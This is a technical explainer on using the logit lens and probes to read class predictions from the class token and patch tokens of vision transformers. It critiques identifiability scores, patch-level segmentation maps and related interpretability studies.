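Unlike GPT-2, a vision transformer can't use one matrix for both input and output. In ViT-B/32, the input matrix takes in 3,072 colour values per patch and the output matrix scores 1,000 classes, so there is no reason to expect a patch's initial state to produce a sensible class.

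When the output matrix lists image classes, researchers lose a useful warning sign. When the lens failed on BLOOM, it often returned the input token, which a researcher could recognise as a copy. In a vision transformer, the lens gives a list of class names even for a patch state that still mostly encodes colours and edges, and nothing in the list shows that the state is still describing the input.

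The readout from the class token's first state is even less informative, because it ranks the 1,000 classes in the same order for every image. The top-ranked class is therefore correct only for images of that class.

In Joseph's example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", among other things. ImageNet has a class for goldfinches but none for "yellow" or "animal". The lens can only rank the classes it has, so a state that encodes only "yellow" may read as "goldfinch", "lemon" or "school bus". In one of Joseph's pictures, the top class for some children was "abaya", a type of robe, which Joseph attributes partly to the small set of classes. Researchers can get a larger set of labels by using CLIP's text encoder.

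Even with a small dictionary, the logits can retain all the information in the state. ViT-B/32's head produces 1,000 logits from 768 numbers. If its rows span all 768 dimensions, someone with all 1,000 logits could reconstruct the state exactly. ViT-L has 1,024 numbers per token, so at least 24 dimensions of its states can have no effect on the logits of a 1,000-class head. With a 100-class head on a 768-number state, at least 668 dimensions have no effect. In practice, people read only the few highest-ranked names, which can be misleading even when the full set of logits retains everything.

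The entries in the two dictionaries also mean different things. A word in a language model's readout is a candidate for what comes next, whereas Vilas and colleagues describe their method as a way to study how a model builds up a category. ImageNet labels whole images. Joseph notes that a photo of a man eating a burrito is labeled "burrito", although it also shows the man, his shirt and the cutlery. Training therefore never provides a correct class for the patch with the shirt.

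A language model's causal attention mask helps trace where a readout came from, because later words can't have contributed to it. Without this mask, a patch in a vision transformer that reads as "tabby cat" may show part of a cat, or it may have received the information from another patch, possibly through the class token. Joseph points out that this makes the direction of information flow unclear, so some techniques developed for language models stop working.

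### Why final patch states cannot affect a class-token model

The architecture of a class-token model makes its output independent of the patches' final states. In ViT-B/32, the class token last takes in information from the patches in the attention layer of block 12, which uses their states from the end of block 11. The MLP layer and the final normalisation then process each of the 50 tokens separately, and the line `x = x[:, 0]` in PyTorch's code passes only the class token to the head.

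No operation after the last attention layer moves information between tokens. For every patch $i$ and every class $k$,

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{logit}_k}{\partial x_i^{12}}=0$$

Replacing all 49 final patch states with random numbers would not change the model's output. The last patch states that affect the output are those that enter block 12, and they do so only through that block's attention layer.

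Vilas and colleagues found that about 61% of the final-layer patches in ViT-B/32 rank the correct class first, but these readouts have no effect on the model's prediction.

Changes to the final patch states don't change the loss, so training never adjusts block 12 to improve them. It adjusts that block's MLP only for its effect on the class token, but the patches go through the same MLP. Any class decoded from a final patch is therefore a by-product of weights trained for other purposes. These include the weights in earlier blocks, which have to prepare patches for the class token to use.

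In a class-token model, the final MLP layer can influence the classification because it updates the class token, which goes straight to the head. Vilas and colleagues suggest that their GAP model may be the only one they tested in which this layer can influence the classification, but that is true only of what the layer adds to the patches.

Patches in earlier blocks can affect the output through later attention layers, but this doesn't show that the model uses the class information the lens displays.

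### When patch logits add up to the model's output

Without normalisation, a GAP model's logits are the average of its patches' logits. With it, the equality depends on where the model normalises. If it normalises each of the $N$ patches first and then averages them, the equality is exact:

$$E\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{LN}(x_i)\right)+c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(E\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i)+c\big)$$

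The equality still holds with the bias, because the average of $N$ copies of $c$ is $c$. But it requires the head to be a single matrix. PyTorch's code has an option to insert a hidden layer with a non-linear function, and the logits of the average would then differ from the average of the logits.

Even when the equality holds, the model can output a class that no patch ranks first. For example, suppose a model has three classes, with $E$ as the identity and no normalisation, and an image has two patches whose final states are $(2,3,0)$ and $(2,0,3)$. The top class is 2 for the first patch and 3 for the second. The average of the two states is $(2,1.5,1.5)$, so the model outputs class 1. A map that labels each patch with its top class would omit class 1, although the full logits show that it comes second in both patches.

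The equality fails if the model averages the patches first and normalises the result. Some GAP implementations have a separate normalisation layer. The code in *Getting 768 feature embedding from ViT*, a question on PyTorch's forum, sets one up when the model uses average pooling. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of the patches and the layer acts on that average, the logits are

$$E\,\mathrm{LN}(\bar{x})+c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma(\bar{x})}\,E\big(\gamma\odot(x_i-\mu(x_i))\big)+E\beta+c\right]$$

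The expression in square brackets differs from the readout of patch $i$ only in that it divides by the standard deviation of the average, $\sigma(\bar{x})$, instead of the patch's own, $\sigma(x_i)$. Normalising each patch separately gives all patches a similar length, which removes the extra weight that patches with large values have in the model's average.

Normalising each patch before averaging can reverse the result. Suppose there are two classes and three patches with states $(9,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,3)$, with $E$ as the identity, $\gamma$ as 1 and no shift or bias. The model averages the states to $(3,2)$, normalises this to $(1,-1)$ and outputs class 1. Normalising the patches separately gives $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which average to $(-\tfrac{1}{3},\tfrac{1}{3})$ and favour class 2.

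Dividing every patch by $\sigma(\bar{x})$, as in the formula, corrects this and gives shares that average exactly to the model's logits. To apply this, the researcher needs to know the model's order of operations. The correction works only for the last block, because the outputs of earlier blocks still pass through other layers.

### Scoring a readout by rank

A vision transformer produces one list of 1,000 classes for each token after each block, which is far too much to inspect by eye. Vilas and colleagues therefore reduce each list to a score called *class identifiability*. Let $k_i$ be the place of the correct class in token $i$'s ranking, where 1 is the top, and let $|C|$ be the number of classes. The score is

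$$r_i=1-\frac{k_i-1}{|C|}$$

The score is 1 when the correct class ranks first and $1-50/1000=0.95$ when it ranks 51st out of 1,000. The lowest possible score is 0.001, when the correct class ranks last, although Vilas and colleagues describe the range as 0 to 1. Random rankings average 0.5005. The class token's first state ranks the classes in the same order for every image, and it also averages 0.5005 on any test set with equally many images of each class, because the correct class then falls in each place equally often.

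"Correct" refers to the label of the whole image. In a photo of a goldfinch, the token for a patch of sky scores 1 if it decodes to "goldfinch" and less than 1 if it decodes to anything else. The score measures how well a token predicts the image's label, so a token with a high score may still describe its own patch badly.

Vilas and colleagues also use the *identifiability rate*, the share of tokens that score exactly 1. Random rankings would give a rate of 0.1% with 1,000 classes and 1% with 100, so rates from models with different class lists are not directly comparable. After the last block, the class token's rate equals the model's ordinary accuracy if the readout includes the normalisation and bias.

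The average score and the rate can differ widely. An average of 0.95 could go with a rate of zero, if every token ranks the correct class 51st, or with a rate of 90%, if 90% of tokens rank it first and the rest rank it around the middle. *Lab Note* found such a gap in the class token of ViT-B/16 at layer 5, where the average was about 0.95 but the correct class came first for only about 10% of images.

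The choice of classes in ImageNet may explain part of that gap. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Suppose a state separates dogs from everything else but contains no information about breed, so that the lens puts the dog breeds in the top 120 places in random order. For an image of a dog, the correct breed would score 0.94 on average but come first less than 1% of the time.

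## How class predictions emerge across the layers

### Rank and accuracy in the class token

The class token enters the first block in the same state for every image, and by the last block it determines the classification. To track this change, Vilas and colleagues applied the class head after every block of seven vision transformers. Three are the standard models ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, which has 24 blocks. A fourth is a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. MIIL was pre-trained with higher-quality labels, Refinement has an extra module that aligns the middle states of all tokens with the classes, and the last model uses global average pooling (GAP).

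Vilas and colleagues took five test images from each class of ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet that includes outlines of the labelled objects. The copy of their code's README at Ecosyste.ms points to a version with 919 classes, which would make 4,595 images.

Average class identifiability rose with depth in all seven models. In *Lab Note*, the class token's identifiability followed a similar curve in ViT-B/16, but ordinary accuracy rose much later, so at layer 5 identifiability was about 0.95 while accuracy was about 10%.

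Much of this delay comes from the scoring rule, because a readout that has only narrowed the classes down to a group, such as dogs, already scores high. With 100 of 1,000 candidates left, the average score is 90% of the way from chance to a perfect 1, but the readout has supplied only 3.3 of the roughly 10 bits needed to pick one class.

Now imagine a class token that gains information at a perfectly even rate, so that the number of remaining candidates falls tenfold every four blocks. Its scores would be:

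| After block | Remaining candidates | Average identifiability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.9505 | 1% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.9955 | 10% |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Most of the gain in identifiability occurs in the first four blocks, while most of the gain in accuracy occurs in the last four. Although both curves are correct, neither can locate the layers that determine the model's prediction.

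The real values after layer 5 don't fit an even spread of ranks, which would give an accuracy of 1% at an identifiability of 0.95. That identifiability means the correct class ranks 51st on average. If it comes first for 10% of images, its average rank in the others is about 57th, so the readout is already right for some images and far off for others. *Lab Note* concludes that the correct class is frequently in the top 5%. That is likely if a minority of images with very poor ranks pulls the average down, but it can't be confirmed from the average alone. The median rank, or the share of images with the correct class in the top five or top 50, would be more informative.

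In an example from Joseph, the readout for a photograph of a cat was "dog" just before the ninth block and changed to "cat" only before the tenth. The "dog" readout counts as an error in the accuracy score, although the model had apparently detected an animal by then.

### The trained head against new probes

The class head may also rank the correct class badly because it is poorly suited to middle-layer states. To test this, *Lab Note* fitted a separate linear probe to the class token at each layer. Probe accuracy rose gradually through the layers in all five models. In ViT-B/16, the middle-layer probes were substantially more accurate than the class head applied to the same states. The class token therefore contains class information that the logit lens doesn't show.

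*Lab Note* interprets this gap as evidence of representational drift, a change in how the label is encoded from layer to layer. Drift would produce such a gap, but it could also have other causes. A probe learns its own bias for each class, so it can correct for a constant that the later layers add to every image, even if the directions that encode the label don't change. Later layers may also discard the early information while the class token collects new evidence from the patches. The label would then be encoded differently at the two depths, but the model wouldn't have translated one encoding into the other. *Lab Note* provides some evidence for this last explanation, because shuffling the early class tokens between images barely changed the models' accuracy.

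Vilas and colleagues also compared the lens with probes, using ViT-B/32 and ten labelled images per class. They trained a probe for every token position and layer, and in some inner layers the probes were more accurate than the lens. They then removed patches in order of their probe scores and measured the model's accuracy after each removal. The scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision.

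The paper's lens method did better on this test than the probes, but the two methods differed in more than the choice of classifier. The probe method ranked patches by how well each one predicted the correct class. The lens method used a gradient that estimates how much the class token's readout would improve if the token attended more to a given patch. This gradient also reflects how the model moves information, so the lens method's success doesn't show that the trained head is better than a probe at reading a single state.

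The steady rise in probe accuracy isn't universal either. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested a ViT-B after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, and again after fine-tuning on each new dataset. After fine-tuning, accuracy increased up to the final layers. Without fine-tuning, the final layer did well on images similar to the pre-training data, but middle layers became more useful as the images grew less similar. When a readout works best at the last layer, this may therefore be partly because the test images resemble the training data.

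A flat curve can be misleading, as a transformer from particle physics shows. The model classifies jets (sprays of particles) by whether a top quark produced them. It has four layers in which particles attend to one another, followed by two blocks that collect the result in a class token. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the readout hardly separated the two kinds of jet through all four particle layers. At the first class block, the average difference between the two logits jumped to about +3.7 for top-quark jets and −2.5 for the others. Training fitted the head only to the output of the class blocks, so the particle layers may still hold information that distinguishes the jets, in a form the head can't decode.

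### The order in which the top classes become fixed

Comparing class rankings across layers also shows when each place stops changing, whether or not the model is right. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) studied this in the class token of ViT-L/16, using 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper defines the $k$-th *saturation layer* as the earliest layer from which the class in place $k$ stays the same until the output. If "tabby cat" takes first place at layer 16 and keeps it, the first saturation layer is 16.

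They found that the places tend to become fixed in order, with the top class first, then the second, and so on up to the fifth. For each image, they compared every pair of saturation layers. If $C$ pairs are in the expected order and $D$ pairs are reversed or tied, the score is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

which is a strict version of a statistic called Kendall's tau. The average was 0.149. This was higher than in any of 1,000 random shufflings, so the tendency is real, but it is weaker than the word "order" suggests. A score of 0.149 corresponds to about 57% of pairs in the expected order, and only 58.94% of images scored above zero. Lioubashevski and colleagues also left out images whose top class became fixed in roughly the last 15% of layers, so the result applies only to images that the model settles fairly early.

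One proposal is that the model works through a series of tasks, first determining the top class and then making a discrete switch to determining the second. Evidence for this comes from a simple classifier trained to predict, from the class token's state, which of five tasks the model was on. It was right 63.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing, on data balanced so that it couldn't rely on depth alone.

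They also ran an intervention on 200 pairs of images. The model gave both images in a pair the same final class but fixed it at least five layers earlier for one than for the other. They took the class token's state from one run and inserted it into the next layer of the other. The top class usually became fixed at the point of insertion if the state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer.

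A simpler explanation fits much of this evidence. In a long list of scores, the gap between neighboring scores is usually largest at the top and shrinks further down. Small updates are therefore less likely to change first place than fourth, so the ranks become fixed in order without any switch. An inserted state that already ranks the final class first would tend to keep it there for the same reason. This is conjecture, but it would also explain why Lioubashevski and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern (an average of 0.082) in a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no tasks. They did not test an untrained vision transformer.

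### Earlier predictions after fine-tuning on damaged images

Researchers can also compare two versions of a model by the depth at which the correct class appears. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* makes this comparison for ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs. "Adversarial" here means ordinary damage that a camera might produce, not images designed to fool the model.

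The original model correctly classified 64.9% of 1,000 new blurred images. Fine-tuning on light, medium and heavy blur raised this to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. Fine-tuning on heavy blur raised the share of images with the correct class in the top ten about half as much, from 90.3% to 95.4%, so much of the benefit came from moving the correct class from near the top into first place. Fine-tuning on either blur or noise did little for images with the other.

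In the early layers, the logit lens gave the correct class about the same probability in all the models. In the middle-to-late layers, that probability was higher in the models trained on the most heavily damaged images. The correct class also became the top prediction at an earlier layer in these models than in the original model, and the effect was larger for blur than for noise.

The average for this last measure covers only images on which the correct class ranked first at some layer, so the set of images differs between models. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the fine-tuned models recognise more images and the additional ones are presumably harder, which should make their average later. A bigger problem is that fine-tuning can change how well the middle layers align with the class head. The readout would then improve at an earlier layer even if the model recognised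 the object no sooner. Fitting new probes to each layer, before and after fine-tuning, would distinguish earlier recognition from better alignment with the head.

The same study provides weak evidence for better alignment. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning improved the predictions, but at the next-to-last block, the features of a blurred image resembled those of the clean original only about as closely as before.

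### Class predictions in the patches

Vilas and colleagues found that patch readouts also improve with depth in every model, with more variation between patches than between class tokens. They measured the identifiability rate after the last block, and also the share of images in which at least one patch ranked the correct class first:

| Model | Patches with the correct class first | Images with at least one such patch | Accuracy of the model |
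|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | not reported | not reported |

All seven rates are far above chance, which is 0.1% for the ImageNet models and 1% for the CIFAR-100 model. Refinement's rate is high partly because its extra module is designed to align every token with the classes.

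The GAP model has the lowest rate of correct patches, although it is the only one whose head uses the patches. This can happen because only the average of the patches has to favour the correct class, so a patch of sky can wrongly favour "kite" as long as other patches outweigh it. The GAP model also has the highest share of images with at least one correct patch, which suggests that its patches disagree with one another more than those of the other models. MIIL has many correct patches overall but fewer images with at least one, so its patches probably tend to be right or wrong together.

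Vilas and colleagues also ran a model with random weights. They report that the share of images with at least one correct patch was significantly higher in the trained models, but they give no figure for the random one. It should be low. If each of 49 patches independently had a 0.1% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct in 4.8% of images, or in 17.8% with the 196 patches of a ViT-B/16. The comparison shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce these readouts. But a randomly initialised model also has a random class head, whose rows don't stand for any class, so it is easy to beat.

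### Cutting the attention between patches

A patch could get its class from its own pixels, from other patches or from the class token. To find out which, Vilas and colleagues first set every attention weight from one patch to another in ViT-B/32 to zero, so that no patch could take information directly from another. The identifiability rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is almost exactly chance. They concluded that patches can't develop a recognisable class in isolation.

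The size of the drop is a reason for caution, because a patch that kept only its own information should still beat chance. A 32-pixel square of zebra stripes, for example, is surely some evidence for "zebra". The intervention may have done more than remove information. Attention weights normally add up to one, so a patch that attends evenly to 50 tokens gives itself a weight of 2%. Setting the weights for all other patches to zero then removes nearly everything the attention layer would have added, including the part that is the same for every image. Vilas and colleagues don't describe rescaling the remaining weights. After several blocks, the states could be so unlike normal ones that neither the MLP layers nor the class head can process them properly.

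A less disruptive test would keep the attention weights and replace only what each patch receives, using either averages over many images or the states of a different image. If the patches' class predictions still fell to chance, that would be much stronger evidence that patches depend on one another. Cutting attention in one block at a time would show at what depth this exchange of information matters.

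In the second experiment, Vilas and colleagues removed the attention weights between the patches and the class token, and the identifiability rate did not change. This rules out the explanation that the class token computes the prediction and the patches copy it. The intervention is also much smaller than the first, removing only one of each patch's 50 sources, so it is less likely to damage the states in other ways. They connect the result with the finding in *Scaling Vision Transformers* that models trained without a class token perform about as well.

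### Why the patches line up with the class head

The two experiments indicate where the class information in patches comes from, but not why it lies along the class head's directions. No experiment has settled this, and the explanation that follows is conjecture.

The class token and the patches go through the same weights. In the last blocks, the class token must attend to patches with evidence for a class, and the attention heads must add that evidence to its stream in a form the class head can use. The same heads update the patches, so a patch that attends to roughly the same places as the class token receives roughly the same update, already in the right form. Preventing this would require the weights to also distinguish patches from the class token.

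This account fits both attention experiments. A patch that can't attend to other patches never receives the evidence, but it loses nothing when it is cut off from the class token. If the account is right, the patches whose attention is most similar to the class token's should also have the readouts most similar to the class token's, which researchers could test.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that high accuracy doesn't depend on readable patches. It constructs a single-layer vision transformer whose class token computes the best possible classifier for a defined problem. In simplified form, each patch supplies a number for every class, the attention layer sums the exponentials of these numbers over all patches, and the head takes the logarithm and adds a bias. The model's accuracy doesn't depend on what the final patch states look like.

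The construction is very different from a trained ViT-B/32, which has 12 blocks and a head without a logarithm. It shows what the weights could be, while the rates of 52% to 80% on ImageNet-S show what training tends to produce. Still, the construction implies that readable patches are a property of particular trained models, so each new model needs its own test.

### Correct patches in misclassified images

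In ViT-B/32, 95.58% of images have at least one patch that ranks the correct class first in the final layer, although the model classifies only 81.71% of images correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that even misclassified images retain information about the correct class in some of their patches. Even if every correctly classified image has such a patch, at least 13.87% of all images must have one and still be misclassified, which is about three quarters of the model's errors.

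But the comparison gives the patches 49 chances to be right and the model only one. If each patch had a 5% chance of naming the correct class, independently of the others, at least one would do so in

$$1-0.95^{49}\approx 0.92$$

or 92% of images. A 5% chance doesn't require much knowledge. If the image shows a dog and the patches pick at random among 20 similar breeds, each will be right 5% of the time. With 196 patches, a 1% chance each would be enough to reach 86%.

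Real patches aren't independent. They exchange information in every block, so they often make the same mistake, which lowers the chance that at least one of them is right. The calculation therefore shows that a figure of 95.58% could occur even if each patch held very little information about the correct class, but it doesn't prove that the patches are guessing.

A suitable control would use a wrong class that is as plausible as the correct one. In one of Vilas and colleagues' examples, ViT-B/32 classifies a photograph of an impala as an ibex. Some patches may well rank "impala" first, but others might rank "gazelle" first. For every misclassified image, a researcher could pick a wrong class that the model confuses with the true one about equally often, and count the images in which at least one patch ranks it first. The claim holds if the correct class turns up much more often than the wrong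 one. If both turn up equally often, the patches contain information only about the general kind of animal.

Even then, the patches may contain nothing that the model's output lacks. When a model misclassifies an image, the correct class is often second or third in its output. In the fine-tuning study, the original ViT-B/16 ranked the correct class first for 64.9% of blurred images but in its top five for 86.0%. So if an image's patches decode to five different classes, a fair test compares them with the model's top five.

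Some of these patches may also decode to the correct class simply because they show the labelled object. When a photograph contains two objects, the model may predict one while the label refers to the other. Consistent with this explanation, Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class emerges earlier and more strongly in patches on the labelled object than in the background.

### Tuned lenses for vision transformers

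A tuned lens would be the obvious way to measure how much of the class token's poor early accuracy is due to drift. Joseph listed this as an open problem in 2024, proposing to train a translator for each block and compare the resulting maps of patch predictions with those from the plain logit lens. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a tuned lens for a vision transformer that classifies images.

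In the closest experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on the visual tokens inside the language model of vision-language models, using about 1.15 million tokens from 2,000 images. The tuned lens produced interpretable readouts 1.8 percentage points more often than the logit lens with one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and less often with the other three.

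This failure may be due more to the training target than to images. A visual token has no correct next word, so even a translator that perfectly matched the model's output at that position would be reproducing an output with no clear meaning.

The patches of a class-token model have the same problem, because their final readouts play no part in the classification. A researcher could instead train the translator to predict the class that the model assigns to the whole image. But then a patch of sky in a goldfinch photograph would have "goldfinch" as its target, and the lens would learn to detect any information about the bird that had reached that patch. This would make the lens much less useful for showing where things are in the image.

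The class token gives a translator a clear training target because its final readout is the model's output. A full translator for ViT-B/32 would have $768^2+768=590{,}592$ parameters per block. Each image supplies only one class token, so ImageNet's training set of over a million images offers far fewer examples than the about 65 million text tokens that Belrose and colleagues used for each lens. That should still be enough to try training one, especially with the thin matrices used to reduce the parameter count for larger language models.

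Such a lens could help break down the gap between the class head and the layer-specific probes. A version that learns only the constant would show how much of the gap comes from an update that is the same for every image. The full version would also show how much comes from a change in directions. If the probes still did better, that would suggest they use class information that the model's own output doesn't reflect.

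Even an accurate tuned lens wouldn't prove that the model processes images in the order the readouts suggest. Belrose and colleagues describe the method as stitching a middle layer onto the output matrix, and earlier research found that a similar map can join two separately trained models with little loss. An accurate lens therefore shows only that a linear map can recover the prediction, not that the later layers apply such a map. The learned map may also hide intermediate steps, as it did on the Mars prompt and as *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns. Lioubashevski and colleagues similarly object that better predictions of the top class could obscure changes further down the ranking.

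*Decoding Vision Transformers* argues that a list of classes can't capture the richness of a visual state. It instead builds on the Diffusion Lens, which uses an image generator to turn a state into a picture, so the readout doesn't depend on the class head.

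## Whether a patch's predicted class describes that patch

Each patch token keeps its place in the sequence through every block, so a researcher can map the image by labelling each square with its patch's top class. If the labels match what the squares contain, a model trained only on whole-image labels has also learned where things are, and the logit lens shows this without further training.

### The emoji logit lens

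Joseph and Neel Nanda drew maps of this kind in 2024. Their *emoji logit lens* labels each patch with an emoji for the class that the class head ranks highest for that patch. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the final-layer readout puts cat emojis on the cat and toilet emojis on the toilet. Joseph concludes that it "basically acts as a segmentation map", which divides an image into regions by what they show.

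A picture of two objects from different classes is a better test than a picture of one object. The model's output has only one top class, so if the patches on each object predict that object's class, the patches on at least one of the objects can't simply be repeating the output.

In other examples, the predicted class fits the patch less well. The children decode to "abaya", the cat first decodes to a dog, and the centre of a green apple decodes to "bagel". The emoji probably hide some errors too. There are only a few dog emoji for ImageNet's many dog breeds, so patches that decode to different breeds will often look as if they agree. Joseph shows only a handful of images and reports no score over a dataset, so this evidence doesn't show how often the maps are right.

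### Correct labels on the background

Vilas and colleagues took five images per class from ImageNet-S and used the object outlines to separate patches showing the labelled object from those showing its surroundings. The correct class reached first place earlier and more often in object patches than in background patches. In the deeper blocks, however, background patches also scored highly. In the last block of ViT-B/32, the identifiability rate was 71.91% for object patches and 56.24% for background patches.

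These figures imply that the predicted classes are a poor map of where the object is. Across all patches, 60.73% decoded to the object's class, so if every patch belongs to one group or the other, about 29% of them show the object. Out of 100 typical patches, 21 of the 29 that show the object decode to its class, and so do 40 of the 71 that show background. About two thirds of the patches that decode to the object's class therefore show background.

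The usual score for a segmentation map is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the map and the true outline share divided by the area that either covers. Here the shared area is 21 patches and the combined area is $29+40=69$, so the IoU is about 30%. Labelling the entire image "goldfinch" would score 29%. This rough calculation uses pooled averages, and individual images will vary, but it suggests that the cat in the toilet is not typical of ViT-B/32's last block.

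Vilas and colleagues offer two explanations for the background patches. They may take in information about the object through attention, or the class head's rows may encode typical surroundings as well as the object itself, in which case a branch is direct evidence for "goldfinch". To separate these, they removed one group of patches from ViT-B/32's input, after adding the position embeddings, and measured the identifiability rate of the remaining patches in the last block:

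| Patches measured | Full image | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Background patches kept about 69% of their original rate without the object. They can't have copied the class from the missing object patches, so much of their evidence must come from the surroundings. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class rows include context. The drop of almost 18 percentage points fits the other explanation, that some background patches normally use information from the object patches.

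The object patches lost 27 points without their surroundings, and Vilas and colleagues take this to show that these patches need context to become more identifiable. The class predicted for an object patch therefore depends partly on the rest of the image.

Removing patches complicates both halves of the experiment. It leaves the model with a shorter sequence than it saw in training, which alone could lower the rates, especially when most of the image is missing. Removing the same number of patches at random would measure this effect. The background patches also keep their position embeddings, so the gap between them reveals the object's rough size and shape, although the outline is very coarse on a seven-by-seven grid.

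### A stronger score on the object is a different result

*The Explainability Illusion* reports a result that at first looks much more favourable. In 97.5% of images, ViT-B/32's average logit for the true class is higher over the object's patches than over the background's. The images come from PartImageNet++, and a patch counts as object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's outline. For class-token models, the readout uses the next-to-last layer, the last one whose patches can affect the output.

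A class's average logit can be higher on the object than on the background even when a map of each patch's top class is poor. Suppose the "goldfinch" logit is 12 on the bird and 10 on the branches, and no other class exceeds 8 anywhere. A heat map of the "goldfinch" logit, with colours scaled from 10 to 12, would show the bird clearly, but a map of top classes would label every patch "goldfinch". The heat map is better for locating a known class, though it still doesn't label the branches correctly.

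Even the comparison of averages fails in some accurate models:

| Model | Images in which the object scores higher | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| ViT-B/32, trained with SAM | 14.4% | 89.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

DeiT is a family of vision transformers with a different training recipe, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. In DeiT-S, the true class has an average logit of −4.73 on the object and −0.57 on the background, so a heat map for "cat" is brighter on the background than on the cat. *The Explainability Illusion* calls such maps *inverted*. Longer vectors on object patches don't explain the inversion, because cosine similarity with the class's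 row ignores length, and the figure for DeiT-S with that measure was still 1.3%.

Its single-layer model shows how an accurate classifier can produce either kind of map. For one class, let $e_n$ be the evidence in patch $n$, a positive number. The class token needs the total evidence. Attention also adds the total to every patch, on top of what the patch already holds. If $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of what attention adds, and the head divides by $\alpha$ to compensate, a simplified version of the readouts is

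$$\text{class token: } \log\sum_m e_m,\qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } \log\left(\sum_m e_m+\frac{e_n}{\alpha}\right)$$

The class token's value doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but the patches' values do. If an object patch has evidence 8 and a background patch has evidence 2, the class token always gets $\log 10$. With $\alpha=1$, the object patch gets $\log 18$ and the background patch $\log 12$, so the map is right. With $\alpha=-1$, they get $\log 2$ and $\log 8$, so the map is inverted. When $\alpha$ is very large, both approach $\log 10$ and the map is blank. All three models make identical predictions, so minimizing the training loss doesn't favor any of them.

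Real training does seem to favour upright maps, since most of the classifiers in the study gave them. To find out what influences this, *The Explainability Illusion* trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images, each with an informative patch hidden in random noise. Classifiers tended towards upright maps when the background varied much more than the object and towards inverted maps when it varied much less. But in one set-up for models trained like CLIP, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced one upright map, one inverted map and one with no clear pattern.

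### Position encoding and length of training

The way a model represents position also affects its maps. *LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) compared seven existing position encodings with a new one, also called LookHere, which adds no position vectors to the patches and instead restricts which patches some attention heads can attend to. In each layer of a ViT-B/16, eight of the 12 heads each face one direction, such as up or down-left, and can't attend to patches outside their field of view. The other four can attend to the whole image. Most attention scores also fall with distance. LookHere has three variants, with fields of view of 180, 90 and 45 degrees.

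Fuller and colleagues trained each of the ten versions with eight combinations of settings, for 150 passes through ImageNet, and kept the best model for each version. They then took the head trained on the class token, applied it to the patches, and compared the resulting maps with the ImageNet-S outlines, which cover 12,000 images and 919 classes. Because the head is a small MLP rather than a single matrix, a patch's logits don't split into a sum of contributions, but the head still gives every patch a top class.

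The LookHere models beat 2D-RoPE, the most accurate of the existing encodings, by at least 22% (apparently percentage points) in mean IoU. The best LookHere model correctly classified 81.31% of ImageNet's standard test images, compared with 80.38% for the 2D-RoPE model. Two models can therefore classify images almost equally well even when one model's patch readouts map the contents of an image much more accurately than the other's.

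The appendix repeats Vilas and colleagues' comparison at every layer, on 1,000 images. In the LookHere models, patches on the labelled object had clearly higher identifiability rates than other patches. Models with the other encodings showed this gap only if they had trained for much longer. A map's failure may therefore partly reflect how long the model trained, and a result from one ViT-B/16 may not hold for another.

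Fuller and colleagues' best explanation is *attention collapse*. In the deeper layers of ordinary models, the heads become more alike, and the patches' states lose their connection to the patches' original locations. The directional masks prevent this because each patch's field of view starts from its own position, so patches in different places attend to different, though sometimes overlapping, parts of the image through the same directed head. This fits the conjecture that patches line up with the class head because they attend to roughly the same places as the class token. For example, if all patches attend to the bird, they all receive the bird's class, wherever they are.

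Patches probably keep much of their local information even when the class head doesn't show it. Fuller and colleagues also trained a new linear layer to segment images from the frozen patches. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, the LookHere models reached a mean IoU of 32.4% to 32.7%, compared with 29.9% for 2D-RoPE. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, they reached 55.0% to 55.5%, compared with 47.0%. These gaps are much smaller than the 22-point gap with the class head. The comparison is loose because the datasets and categories differ, but it suggests that the 2D-RoPE patches hold a good deal of information about their own squares in directions that the class head doesn't map to the right class.

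### Patches that store information about the whole image

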